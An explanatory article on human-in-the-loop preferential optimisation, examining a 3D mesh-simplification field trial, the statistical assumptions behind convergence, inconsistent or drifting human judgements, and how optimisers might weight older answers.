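# Human-in-the-loop optimisation: how it fails, when it should stop and who controls the result

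## How a person and an optimiser search together

Human-in-the-loop optimisation is a way to find a good result when a person can recognise one but nobody can write down in advance what makes it good. A program, the optimiser, proposes a few results. A person judges them, and the optimiser uses the judgements to choose what to propose next. This loop repeats until the person or the program stops it. Researchers have built such systems for designing materials and animations, adjusting the colours of photographs and restoring images.

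In *The Human in the Infinite Loop*, Ou, Buschek and colleagues (2022) describe a system they built with an industrial partner to help artists simplify 3D models. The surface of a 3D model is a mesh of flat polygons, mostly triangles, and a complex model can have millions of them. Removing polygons makes the model faster to draw but can spoil its shape. The algorithm that removes them has nine parameters. The artist uploads a model, and within seconds or minutes the server returns four simplified versions, each made with different parameter settings. The artist inspects them, with the wireframe (the bare edges of the polygons) switched on if needed, and rates each from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent), or 0 to skip a version with faulty geometry. The system uses these ratings to compute four new versions. The artist continues until one is satisfactory, or resets the search.

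The system relies on the artist's professional judgement to trade off how the model looks when rendered, how its edges run and how well it keeps its volume.

### The problem in symbols

Let $p$ be one complete setting of the nine parameters and $\mathcal{P}$ the set of all such settings. $M(p)$ is the model that comes out under setting $p$, and $h(M(p))$ is the artist's judgement of it. The task is to find

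$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\,h(M(p)),$$

the setting at which the judgement is highest.

This looks like any other optimisation problem, except that no program can compute $h$. Each value takes a person's time. With only ten values for each parameter there are a billion settings, and at four a round the artist would need 250 million rounds to see them all. The optimiser therefore has to infer the rest of $h$ from a few dozen answers.

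The formula also treats $h$ as a single function of the result alone, so it leaves out the round, the other three versions on the screen, and how long the artist has been working. Most of the method's problems come from these omissions.

### Preference, judgement and choice

In *The Intelligence in the Loop*, a doctoral thesis at LMU Munich, Ou (2023) distinguishes preference, choice and judgement. A preference is a state of mind that nobody else can observe and that may be absent when the person faces the options. A choice is the observable act of picking or rating, and judgement is the process that leads from preference to choice. Ou follows the philosopher Daniel Hausman in keeping the concept of preference, though some theorists would speak only of choices. The loop gives a good reason to keep it, because without preferences an artist could never choose wrongly. An artist may have no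 preference between two versions, or may prefer the one with cleaner edges but rate the other higher because the wireframe view was turned off.

The optimiser receives only choices. To infer the person's preferences from them, its designers assume a latent utility, a hidden score that the person attaches to every possible result, with higher scores for results they like better. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024) gives the standard result from economics that, for a finite set of results, such a score exists exactly when the person's preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, of any two results, the person finds at least one to be as good as the other. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling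 or cubing every score leaves the preferences unchanged.

Reasonable people break both conditions. In Ou's example against transitivity, someone picks A over B and B over C with one objective in mind, then notices a further objective when comparing A with C, and picks C. Completeness fails when the artist cannot say which of two versions with quite different flaws is better. This differs from finding them equally good, because repairing one small flaw in either of two equal versions would make it the better one, whereas an artist who cannot compare them often still cannot choose after the repair.

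Limited eyesight alone can also cause trouble, because a judgement of "no difference" does not carry over from pair to pair. Benavoli describes the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's threshold model, in which a person reports a preference only when the gap in utility exceeds some minimum. If the minimum is 1 and three versions have utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1.4, the artist sees no difference between the first and second or between the second and third, but prefers the third to the first.

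Most optimisers cannot record that a person is unable to say which of two results is better. The standard formalism counts two results as equally good whenever the person strictly prefers neither, so it treats "I can't say" as "they are the same". Ou lists nine optimisers of this kind, of which one models indifference and none models incomplete preference.

### From four ratings to four new proposals

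The 3D system uses preferential Bayesian optimisation, which *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) presented as a general framework. The method needs comparisons rather than scores, so the system first converts the artist's ratings into comparisons. Suppose the artist rates versions 1 to 4 as 3, 4, 5 and 1. Version 3 then beats the other three, version 2 beats versions 1 and 4, and version 1 beats version 4, which makes six comparisons. In general, $n$ versions with distinct ratings yield $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons.

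The usual reason for converting ratings to pairwise comparisons is that people are better at comparing two things than at placing one thing on a scale. But the conversion discards the size of the difference between ratings, so 5 against 1 counts the same as 5 against 4. It also makes the preferences in every round look consistent, because four numbers can always be put in order. An artist who would have given circular preferences if asked pair by pair (A over B, B over C, C over A) cannot do so with ratings.

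Next comes an allowance for error. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, gives the probability that a person picks $a$ over $b$ when their latent utilities are $u(a)$ and $u(b)$:

$$P(a \succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(a)-u(b))}}.$$

When two options have equal utility, the person is equally likely to pick either. With a gap of 1 the person picks the better option about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3 about 95%. González and colleagues use the same curve, with the signs reversed because they look for a minimum. The size of a gap has a meaning under this model, which it did not when utility only ranked the options, and utility is in effect measured in units of the noise in the person's choices.

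How often the person errs depends only on the gap between the two options, so repeating the question is an easy way to reduce error. If the person is asked three times about a gap of 1 and the majority answer is taken, the better option wins about 82% of the time, provided the mistakes are independent.

The comparisons so far concern only versions that the artist has seen. To say anything about the others, the optimiser needs a rule by which similar settings get similar utilities. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, supplied one (with a slightly different error curve). A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions, here over all the shapes the latent utility might have. For any handful of settings it treats the utilities as jointly normal, and a function called the kernel says how strongly two of them go together. A common kernel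 is

$$k(p,p')=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \frac{(p_i-p'_i)^2}{2\ell_i^2}\Big),$$

where $\ell_i$, the lengthscale, expresses how far parameter $i$ must move before the utility stops resembling its old value. Two settings that differ by one lengthscale in a single parameter have a correlation of about 0.61; at three lengthscales it is about 0.01. Bayes' rule then combines this prior with the comparisons. No simple exact formula exists for the outcome, so Chu and Ghahramani approximate it. What comes out, for every setting, is an estimate of its utility and a measure of how uncertain the estimate is.

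Benavoli illustrates the effect with an invented person, Alice, who compares room temperatures in pairs. The sixteen temperatures, from 10 to 25 degrees, make 120 possible pairs. After 19 comparisons, none involving 18 degrees, the model's predictions leave it unclear whether Alice prefers 20 degrees to 18. After 40, the model gives a probability close to 1 that she does, although she has never been asked to compare those two. A third of the possible comparisons was enough in this example, but Alice's answers were perfectly consistent.

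It remains to choose the next proposals. An acquisition function scores each candidate by how worthwhile it would be to show it, and it has to balance exploiting (showing what already looks good) against exploring (showing what the model knows little about). A classic choice is expected improvement, which *Sequential Preference-Based Optimization* (2018) applies to comparisons with the person's current favourite:

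$$\mathrm{EI}=d\,\Phi(d/s)+s\,\phi(d/s).$$

Here $d$ is the candidate's estimated utility minus the favourite's, $s$ is the uncertainty of the estimate, and $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal curve. A safe candidate, estimated at 0.1 above the favourite with an uncertainty of 0.1, scores 0.11. A wild one, estimated at 0.3 below the favourite with an uncertainty of 1, scores 0.27, so the optimiser shows the artist the wild one. This is correct behaviour for a search, and it means that a person who has seen a good result will regularly see worse ones afterwards.

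González and colleagues found that expected improvement tends to search too close to settings that already look good, so they prefer a rule with more randomness. The program draws one possible utility function at random from the current distribution, takes the setting that does best under it, and pairs it with the setting that makes the outcome of the comparison least certain. The person picks a winner, and the program adds the answer to its data and refits the Gaussian process. After a fixed number of comparisons, the program reports the setting with the highest average chance of winning.

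*Preferential Batch Bayesian Optimization* (Siivola, Dhaka and colleagues, 2020) extended the scheme to groups of two or more proposals, which is what an artist with four versions on the screen needs. Ou's later experiments use the Expected Utility of the Best Option, a rule that favours the pair whose better member is expected to have the highest utility. In *LILO* (2025), the person answers in free text, which a language model turns into comparisons. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (Wu and Gardner, 2026) derived an exact formula for a rule that looks one answer ahead, a calculation that earlier researchers had considered intractable.

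The preferential method performed impressively in tests by González and colleagues. On one two-dimensional problem, it had a good solution after 200 comparisons, while a rival method that ignores the similarity between settings had almost converged after 4,000. But no person took part in the tests. The answers were random draws from the formula above, applied to four standard test functions with one or two parameters each. The tests therefore show that the method finds the optimum when answers fit its own model of how people answer, but not that it works for an artist with nine parameters. At six comparisons a round, 200 comparisons would also take that artist more than thirty rounds.

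### Where the idea came from

The phrase "human in the loop" is older than human-in-the-loop optimisation and used to mean something else. Ou traces it to engineering, where the human was a kind of servo mechanism, a component that watches a machine and corrects it. In one early use, from the 1980s, a hidden operator rewrote the commands that a program had failed to parse. Unverifiable World's *The Human at the Console* describes the engineer Thomas Sheridan's "supervisory control", in which the human oversaw the automation and stepped in when necessary. In all of these, the goal was more or less known and the machine was the weak part.

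Design Galleries, a 1997 computer graphics project, computed widely scattered parameter settings and laid out the results for the user to pick from. The machine did this reliably, and the goal was now in the user's head. Ou and colleagues call the project the ancestor of today's systems and note that its creators assumed the process would always converge on a result the user wanted. Researchers later took the statistics of paired comparison, already decades old by 1997, combined them with Gaussian processes and built them into such loops, which made the search far more efficient. Developers of language models use the same statistics when they apply the Bradley-Terry formula to turn people's comparisons of two answers into a reward for training. They have also adopted the belief in convergence, largely without examining it.

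### Why the loop should end in what the person wants

Spelled out, that belief is the conclusion of an argument with six assumptions.

1. The person's answers are complete and consistent, apart from random error. There is an answer to every comparison, and the answers fit one latent utility once the noise has averaged out.
2. The objective by which the person judges is fixed. The artist who starts out wanting few polygons still wants few polygons in round ten, and to the same degree.
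3. The proposals do not alter the objective. Seeing the versions informs the artist about the versions and leaves the wish as it was.
4. The answers stay accurate throughout. The twentieth rating deserves as much weight as the second.
5. Satisfaction tracks quality. The person is more satisfied with better results, and so does not stop happily at a poor one or walk away from an excellent one.
6. The optimiser can produce a wanted result. Somewhere in $\mathcal{P}$ there is a setting whose outcome the person would accept.

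If all six assumptions hold, the kernel suits the task and there are enough rounds, the program's estimate approaches the person's latent utility, and the estimate's peak approaches the setting the person likes best. The errors are random and do not get worse, so they average out as answers accumulate. The objective does not change, so the program can pool answers from every round. Assumption 6 makes the preferred setting worth reaching, and assumption 5 means that the person will recognise it when the search gets there.

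Assumption 3 is a special case of assumption 2, since an objective that never changes is not changed by proposals either. It has its own number because different causes of change call for different remedies. A client who asks for a smaller file halfway through only makes the optimiser's data out of date, but if the optimiser's own proposals have changed what the artist wants, it has helped set the target it is supposed to find.

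Ou and colleagues ran a field trial in which most searches ended without a satisfactory model, and they single out complete preferences and a stable utility function as the assumptions their system violated. Research has made the most progress on the random error that assumption 1 allows for. According to Ou, some preferential methods are theoretically guaranteed to converge even when choices are noisy, but noise makes the search take many more rounds. Extra rounds help only against random error. They don't help when the optimiser cannot produce the wanted result, and each one gives the artist more time to tire and more proposals that could change their idea of what the model should look like.

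## Inconsistent answers and searches that never settle

The argument for convergence assumes that a person's answers fit one latent utility, apart from random slips, and that the optimiser can produce something the person would accept. Ou and colleagues did not set out to test either assumption when they gave their 3D system to working artists. They expected it to converge quickly, but it mostly did not, and they had to explain why.

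### Two artists and twenty volunteers

In the three-month field trial, two full-time technical artists used the system almost daily, alongside any other software they liked for inspecting models. One had more than three years of industry experience and the other more than eight. They produced 549 sequences, each running from the first four versions of a model until the artist accepted a result or reset the search. In 415 of these, the artist stopped in the first round, before asking for an optimised set. The other 134 sequences used the optimiser and ran for 4.1 rounds on average and 23 at most. Of these, 16 (11.9%) ended with a satisfactory model.

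The figure of 11.9% covers only the searches that used the optimiser. An artist might stop in the first round because one of the four versions was already good enough or because all four were hopeless, and Ou and colleagues do not report how many of the 415 sequences that ended there were successes. The system therefore satisfied the artists in between 3% of sequences, if none of the 415 were successes, and 79%, if all of them were.

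The researchers recruited 20 people for a lab study to see whether the failures would recur under controlled conditions. Four had more than a year of industrial experience in 3D modelling and the rest had none. Each person simplified five models (a monkey, a teapot, a rose, a cow and a pumpkin) twice, once with the wireframe showing and once without, and had to balance the number of polygons against the loss of quality. Participants could stop when satisfied; otherwise, the researchers stopped them at the 11th round. Of the 200 sequences, 97 (48.5%) ended with a satisfactory model.

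The cap ended some of the other 103 searches, but not all. Only 79 searches reached a fourth round, so 121 ended sooner. Since 97 searches succeeded in total, at least 24 of those 121 ended without a satisfactory model. Ou and colleagues do not explain why these searches stopped early.

Neither study had a comparison group, which matters because the person decides when to stop. A program that ignored the ratings and showed random versions would also sometimes produce one that satisfied the person. So the 97 successes do not show that the ratings steered the search. The 118 failures in the field also do not show that the artists would have been better off without the system, since simplifying such models by hand usually takes days or weeks.

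### Ratings that did not rise

The ratings contained some signal, but their link to polygon loss was weak. In the field, the median model rated "excellent" had lost 81% of its polygons, against 75% for models rated "fair" or "terrible". In the lab, the medians were 67% for "excellent" and 60% for "good". Over the whole rating scale, Kendall's tau, a measure of how far two orderings agree (0 for no association, 1 for full agreement), was 0.07 in the field and indistinguishable from zero in the lab. In the slides for their 2022 conference talk, the researchers ask whether the optimisation worked and answer "Partially".

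In a successful search, the ratings should start low and scattered and end high and close together. Ou and colleagues looked for this pattern in the 79 lab sequences that had at least four rounds. The augmented Dickey-Fuller test classed 36 sequences as stationary, meaning that they kept returning to the same level. The researchers ran the Mann-Kendall test on the other 43. This test takes every pair of rounds and counts how often the later one has the higher value. The mean rating rose significantly in only four sequences, and the scatter shrank in only one. A further test on the optimiser's estimate of the best polygon reduction found three rising sequences and six falling ones. The researchers conclude that neither the ratings nor the optimiser's results improved from round to round.

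That conclusion is stronger than the tests allow. They exclude anyone who was satisfied by round three, which accounts for at least 18 of the 97 successes, so they cover only the slower searches. The sequences were also very short for this kind of test. Four values can fall in 24 orders, of which one rises throughout and one falls throughout, so even an unbroken rise over four rounds has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.08, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The four rising sequences are reported at p < 0.001, which requires at least seven rounds. Short sequences do not fully explain the result, however. The 200 sequences averaged 5.1 rounds, so the 79 long ones must have averaged more than eight, and many of them were long enough for the tests to detect a steep rise.

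The mean rating is a doubtful measure of progress. It averages over four versions, including any that the optimiser shows only to learn about a new region, so the best of the four can improve while the mean stays the same. Means are also comparable across rounds only if a 3 in round two means the same as a 3 in round eight. One of the field artists admitted that he tended to give one version in each round a terrible rating, a habit that will keep ratings flat however good the models become.

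### Three odd ratings

The researchers went through ratings that looked inconsistent with the two artists and asked for the reasons. They describe three cases in detail.

In one case, artist A rated four versions of a head 5, 3, 4 and 1, although the last two were identical. One copy therefore beat the second version and the other lost to it, and no single utility can account for both results without an error somewhere. The optimiser could not detect this because its Gaussian process works on parameter settings, not on the finished meshes. If two quite different settings had produced the same head, the data would have marked one region of the settings as good and the other as bad. The artist said that his ratings depended strongly on what he had seen before, and that he had sometimes switched to a different objective along the way.

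Artist B rated four versions of a cylinder 5, 4, 3 and 2. The versions rated 4 and 3 were almost the same, but the one rated 3 had fewer polygons and better symmetry. He said the one rated 4 handled the difficult inner edges better, but the researchers found similar defects there in both. This is weak evidence that his rating was wrong, because an experienced artist may well care about a detail that the researchers' measures leave out.

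In the last case, the artist gave all four versions of a wheel a 5, although one had faulty geometry on the back and should have got a 0. The interface showed the wheel from the front, and he judged it quickly without turning it round. He would presumably have rejected the faulty version had he seen the back, so his preferences were not the problem. Asking him again with the wheel facing the same way would not have helped.

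Ou and colleagues chose these cases because they looked odd. They prove that such ratings occur in professional work, but not how often.

### How answers can disagree

The usual optimiser treats every disagreement between answers as random error, such as a moment's inattention, which a few more answers will correct. The mistake with the wheel was not random, because it would have repeated itself, and other disagreements do not involve a mistake.

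Suppose an artist compares three versions of a model. A has the cleanest edges and 60,000 polygons, B has slightly rougher edges and 50,000, and C has the roughest edges and 40,000. The artist judges by the edges and ignores a difference of 10,000 polygons, so they prefer A to B and B to C. But A has 20,000 more polygons than C, a third of A's total, and the artist finds that too much to ignore. They therefore prefer C to A for its lower polygon count. Each answer is sensible, and the artist would give the same ones if asked again the next day.

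No latent utility fits them, since they are not transitive. The Bradley-Terry model still returns an estimate. Write $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ for the three gaps $u(A)-u(B)$, $u(B)-u(C)$ and $u(C)-u(A)$. They add up to zero whatever the utilities are, so the best fit solves

$$\max_{d_1+d_2+d_3=0}\;\prod_{i=1}^{3}\frac{1}{1+e^{-d_i}},$$

and the solution is $d_1=d_2=d_3=0$. All three versions get the same utility and each answer gets a probability of one half. A person who answers the same way every time thus leaves the same estimate as a person who tosses a coin. Repeating the three questions makes matters worse, since it only increases the confidence that the versions are equally good.

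Indifference and incomplete preference can also look like noise. Ou points out that a person who thinks "I don't care" or "I don't know" may choose at random. This does little harm when an artist is indifferent, because either version would do. But when an artist hasn't yet worked out whether clean edges matter more than a well-kept volume, the optimiser still records a preference for one of them and uses it to guide the search.

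An interface that offers only one of these two answers will mix them up. Ou ran an online experiment in which 360 people worked with an optimiser to summarise news articles or adjust the colours of photographs, using one of six interfaces. All six let people answer "I don't know", but not all of them allowed ties. People who had to rank four results without ties answered "I don't know" significantly more often than people who could rank two results as equal. Some of those answers probably came from people who were indifferent but couldn't record a tie. The optimisers discarded both kinds of answer, and *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) still lists no optimiser that considers incomplete preferences.

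The 3D system had no "I don't know" button. An artist could give two versions the same rating or skip one because its geometry was faulty, but couldn't report being unable to compare two versions with sound geometry.

### Why the searches failed

Ou and colleagues think the failures probably began with human error, though they acknowledge that their data show only correlations. Their reason is that the system started every search from the same prior, the initial assumptions about how the latent utility behaves. This is a weak argument, because a prior that suited the task badly would have done so in every search. Theirs had a single lengthscale for all nine parameters, as if a step of a given size mattered equally in each, so a search might fail even if the artist were perfectly consistent.

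The optimiser may also have still been exploring when the artists gave up. An average field search showed about 16 versions and gave the optimiser at most 25 comparisons from which to learn the effect of nine parameters. The simulated searches by González and colleagues needed 200 comparisons for two parameters. *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* (2025) says Bayesian optimisation is attractive because it needs fewer evaluations from people than other methods do, but 25 comparisons is very few. In later experiments, Ou had participants judge four rounds of quasi-random samples before the optimiser made its first proposal. Sixty per cent of the 2022 lab searches ended before the fourth round. One artist complained that it was frustrating to see more flawed versions after a partly good one, which is what happens when an optimiser is still exploring.

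Ou later tested the thesis's optimisers on four standard functions with 5 to 20 parameters, and they did better than random exploration. So the method can learn from consistent answers with more than a couple of parameters. But this was a newer system with a different rule for choosing proposals, and beating random exploration is a weak test.

It may also be that no setting would have produced what the artists wanted, which would be a failure of assumption 6. A mesh cannot preserve all the geometric properties of a smooth surface at once, according to a theorem in geometry processing, so every simplification loses some of them. Ou and colleagues note that automatic methods often produce unusable results for large models and awkward shapes. The field models had up to hundreds of parts and millions of polygons, and the study's public repository has a separate category for field sessions with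 broken models that the system could not process. The lab models were simpler, and the success rate was four times as high in the lab as in the field. This fits the explanation but does not establish it, because most of the lab participants were beginners and may have been easier to please.

If the algorithm had reached its limit, a consistent artist's ratings would level off below the top. The 36 stationary sequences could be examples of this. The artist cannot report that the model they want is out of reach and can only give low ratings, which make the optimiser search elsewhere among the same settings.

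Most of these searches would probably have failed from too few answers alone, even if the artists had been perfectly consistent. Inconsistent ratings must have made things worse, but nobody has measured by how much. To find out, researchers could rerun the searches with a simulated artist whose answers always fit one utility and count how many still fail. Ou and colleagues suggest a similar simulated study, with controlled noise, for comparison with real decisions.

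### A perfect optimiser and a user who answers at random

Ou describes a thought experiment in which engineers have built a perfect optimiser. It learns from everything observable about a user's choices and arrives at exactly the preference in the user's mind after a finite number of steps. A user then tries to trick it by answering at random, whatever is on the screen. Ou asks which preference the machine would align with but leaves the question open, and wonders whether a person could answer truly at random, without some influence from earlier experience.

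If the answers really are random, they are equally likely whichever result the user prefers. They therefore contain no information about the preference, so no optimiser could recover it, and the perfect optimiser cannot exist for this user. The guarantee that it would find the preference depends on assumption 1, because it covers only people whose choices reveal a preference.

A real optimiser would still return a result. In each round one of the four versions wins by chance, and the program raises its estimate of the utility of nearby settings. With unlimited answers the estimated utility would flatten out, but after ten rounds it still has a peak, which the program reports just as it would for a sincere user. In both cases the machine has aligned with a list of answers, but a sincere user's list reflects something the user wants.

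Elsewhere in the thesis, Ou considers replacing the person with a generator of random choices. By the Borel-Cantelli lemma, the generator would almost surely make a sequence of choices that leads to the desired result, given unlimited rounds. But it would carry on to the next round, because it has no wish of its own and so cannot recognise the result. A person who rated at random but stopped on seeing a result they wanted would be doing a random search, and would sometimes end up with a good model.

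Few people try to mislead a program that is simplifying their 3D models, but Ou and colleagues cite a report that users may give flawed answers on purpose when a system fails to satisfy them. An artist who has to rate two versions but cannot compare them may also answer at random, without meaning to deceive. The optimiser cannot distinguish these cases from the answers alone.

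## When the person's objective changes during the search

The second assumption behind convergence is that the person's objective stays fixed, but artist A in the field trial changed his. He told Ou and colleagues that he sometimes "stopped giving a higher score because I had decided on a different objective", for example to keep more visual quality and accept a smaller cut in polygons. The optimiser had no way to detect the change, so it kept combining his new ratings with the old ones as if they all measured the same objective.

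Suppose the artist scores each version by a weighted sum of visual quality and polygon reduction, both on a scale from 0 to 1, with weight $w$ on quality and $1-w$ on reduction. Version X has quality 0.9 and reduction 0.5. Version Y has quality 0.6 and reduction 0.9. At $w=0.4$ the artist prefers Y, by 0.78 to 0.66. At $w=0.7$ the artist prefers X, by 0.78 to 0.69. The order flips at $w=4/7$, so an artist whose weight moves past that point will contradict an earlier answer without making a mistake.

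It is less of a problem if the artist becomes stricter. Marking all four versions one point lower doesn't change their order, and the 3D system learns only from the order within each round.

### Four reasons for a changed answer

Suppose the artist prefers Y to X in round two and X to Y in round eight. One of the answers may be a random slip. The artist may have cared more about quality from the start, but discovered how much dents bothered them only after seeing several dented models. They may have deliberately changed their goal, as the field artist did. Or the circumstances may have changed. If the client now wants the model for a close-up, the artist still wants a model that looks right and draws fast enough, but a different version now meets that goal.

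How the optimiser should use the round-two answer depends on why it conflicts with the later one. If one answer was a slip, the optimiser should keep both and average them. If the artist has since discovered what they want, the old answer was wrong even when they gave it. If they deliberately changed their objective, the old answer was right at the time but is now out of date. If circumstances changed, it is also out of date, but it may become valid again if the client reverses the decision. In all of these cases, an old preference for a version with both better quality and fewer polygons stays valid, because it holds however the artist weighs the two.

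The optimiser receives the same two answers in all four cases. Asking the question again would reveal a slip, since the artist would probably not make it twice, but it would not distinguish between the other three cases. The artist could usually explain the reason, as the field artist did when the researchers interviewed him, but the interface had no place to record it.

Ou and colleagues let artists reset the search, a sensible step after a change of goal, but counted every optimised search that ended in a reset as unsatisfactory. Some of the 118 field failures may therefore have been searches in which the artist worked out what they wanted and started again.

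### Whether there was a preference to discover

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no existing preference to discover. *An Unverifiable World* summarises his claim that people frequently construct a preference when asked for it, influenced by the wording of the question, the options on offer and whatever reference point comes to mind. On this view, the artist had no settled weight on quality before the search, and the optimiser's target, the setting $p^{*}$, did not exist until the artist had answered some questions.

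The opposing view is that people have stable preferences but report them badly, because they forget to mention things, misread the options or lack words for what they like. Economists have long known that what people say they want often differs from what they choose, and this view attributes the difference to poor reporting. On this view, the search has a fixed target, and better questions should bring the answers closer to it.

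People's answers will vary with the question whether their preferences are stable or constructed, so such variation cannot show which view is right. The views differ on what happens if two groups of similar artists see different versions early on and then get plenty of time and information. The groups should reach the same objective if their preferences are stable, but could reach different ones, and would defend them, if their preferences are constructed. Which view is right probably also depends on the subject. An artist with eight years' experience is likely to have firm views about faulty geometry but may have none about how many polygons a particular dent is worth.

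### Criteria that people form while grading

The best-known observations of this process come from people who evaluate language models. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) asked nine practitioners to use EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a model's outputs. The model had to identify and describe up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets. The participants chose criteria and graded outputs with a thumbs up or down, and EvalGen searched for checks that agreed with their grades.

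Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift. They added criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants at first failed any output that included anything other than proper nouns. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to do some grading to find out what those criteria were. One of them said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

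Another participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to match their earlier grades. This is the opposite of the inconsistency that caused problems for the 3D system. The answers look as if they came from a fixed objective because the person is copying how they graded before, so an optimiser that checks only for contradictions would not detect the problem.

Shankar and colleagues suspect that the participants' criteria would not have settled even with more time, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw and new outputs would keep arriving. This is a conjecture, since participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool and only three went back for another round of revising their criteria.

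*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) recorded people's criteria before and after they saw outputs. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users read a request to a language model, wrote down what a good answer should contain, then read three answers and revised or added to their list. The experts began with professional content, such as limits on added sugar, and focused more on presentation after reading the answers. The dietitians wrote no criteria about how understandable the answer was before reading the answers, and an average of 4.2 each afterwards.

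The researchers ask whether this is criteria drift or overfitting, where people fit their standards to the few examples they happened to see. Some of the additions look like discovery. One dietitian with 17 years' experience ruled out the paleo diet after an answer recommended it, and presumably already held that opinion. Other additions look more like copying, as when an answer opened by calling a product a poor choice and a dietitian then added that answers should say right away whether a product is an ideal choice.

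The study's design cannot show how much the outputs influenced participants' criteria. All participants in a field read the same three answers to each request, so nobody knows whether different answers would have led them to different criteria. No group revised its list without reading answers, and people often think of something new when asked again. The researchers note that some themes got fewer criteria the second time, but the second count covers only new and revised criteria, so a dietitian who kept an old criterion unchanged would lower the count without having changed their mind.

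People may also revise a criterion because they wrote it badly. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a project in which experts compared a chatbot's answers with the scores a language model gave those answers. Where they disagreed with the scores, they tried to clarify the wording of the criteria, refined the numerical scales and added guidance. The experts could change the criteria without changing their opinion of the answers, which fits the view that people have stable preferences but report them badly.

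Designers of newer tools have accepted that users form criteria after they start seeing outputs. Attune, a scoring tool presented in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), has users derive criteria by looking at what outputs with the same score have in common and how they differ from the rest. This helps people who don't yet know what they want, but it ties their standards more closely to what the model happened to produce.

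### How much of the change is noise

A change in a person's answers is poor evidence that their objective has changed unless someone measures how much the answers vary when the objective stays the same. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tried to measure this variation. They had 63 researchers at Duke University rate seven research ideas on each of two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, six ideas came from a language model. The seventh came from a published paper and appeared both times, but participants did not know it would be repeated.

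The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points out of 10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise may be chance. Individual ratings moved a good deal more. The standard error of a single rating was 1.585 points, and since both ratings contain error, the smallest change in one person's rating that stands out from the noise is

$$1.96\times\sqrt{2}\times 1.585\approx 4.4 \text{ points}.$$

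A researcher who gave the idea a 4 and later an 8 may not have changed their mind. The paper's title says that judgement drifts, but its data fit random error about as well. A third rating would have helped distinguish the two, because ratings that differ only through error should be no further apart after three months than after a day, whereas drift would widen the gap.

The participants' weights for originality, clarity and six other qualities in the overall score did not change significantly. This mildly supports assumption 2, because comparisons reverse when weights change. But these researchers were rating a handful of ideas rather than searching for the best one, so they had less reason to change their goals than an artist who rejects round after round.

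Zhang and colleagues also tuned an automatic evaluator to the first ratings and used it to pick the language model's ideas for the second occasion. The new picks scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones. Subtracting each person's change on the repeated idea turned that gain into −0.16, and the researchers conclude that tuning to one set of ratings brings only transient improvement. However, the interval around −0.16 runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes both zero and the full gain of 0.29, so it is unclear whether the improvement lasted.

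Repeating an idea is still useful, and Ou and colleagues suggest a similar check for the loop, in which the artist rates a result from an earlier round a second time. If the rating has changed, a further repeat would help to separate a slip from a lasting change. They point out that every such check adds rounds for the artist.

### Learning first, deciding later

Researchers in interactive multi-objective optimisation, a neighbouring field, expect people to change their minds. They study problems in which several goals conflict. For example, past a certain point an artist can only remove more polygons by accepting worse edges. Researchers often divide the search into two phases. In the learning phase, the person explores the possible trade-offs and works out which they would accept. In the decision phase, they pick a region of those trade-offs and refine the result within it.

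An optimiser built this way could use answers from the learning phase to choose what to show next, but give them little or no weight when estimating what the person finally wants. This suits both accounts of preference, because the person needs the early rounds whether they are discovering an objective or constructing one.

Two of the nine EvalGen users graded some outputs before choosing criteria, and both found it very useful. Another, who had not, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. At four versions per round, seeing 20 examples would take five rounds, but the average optimised search in the field ended after 4.1 rounds. Many of the artists may have spent their whole search learning what they wanted, while the optimiser treated their choices as decisions.

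Someone also has to decide when the learning phase is over. A program can guess from the person's answers, for instance by waiting until they stop contradicting each other, but the EvalGen user who graded to match earlier grades would have passed that test. Letting the person declare the end of the phase is simpler.

### Giving old answers less weight

When nobody reports a change, an optimiser can still protect itself by trusting recent answers more. Suppose an artist has compared versions A and B twenty times and favoured A by 16 to 4, with the two kinds of answer evenly mixed. The next eight answers all favour B. Random error is a poor explanation. If the artist still preferred A and erred one time in five, eight errors in a row would have a probability of $0.2^8$, or about 1 in 390,000. (A mistake that repeats itself, like judging the wheel only from the front, remains possible.)

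Pooling all 28 answers gives A the win by 16 to 12, and B would need 13 new answers in a row to take the lead. Now multiply the weight of each answer by 0.9 for every answer that came after it. The eight new answers have a total weight of

$$1+0.9+\dots+0.9^{7}=\frac{1-0.9^{8}}{1-0.9}\approx 5.7,$$

and the twenty old ones together have about 3.8, of which four fifths goes to A. B wins by about 6.5 to 3.0, and would have taken the lead after only five new answers.

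The price is a shorter memory. For a discount of $\gamma$ per answer, the effective number of answers (how many equally weighted answers would give an equally precise estimate) can never exceed

$$\frac{(\sum_k \gamma^k)^2}{\sum_k \gamma^{2k}}=\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which is 19 for $\gamma=0.9$. Consider an artist whose objective never changes and who picks the better of two similar versions 60% of the time. After 200 answers, a pooled count favours the wrong version with a probability of about 0.2%. The discounted count favours the wrong one nearly a fifth of the time, and further answers do not improve it.

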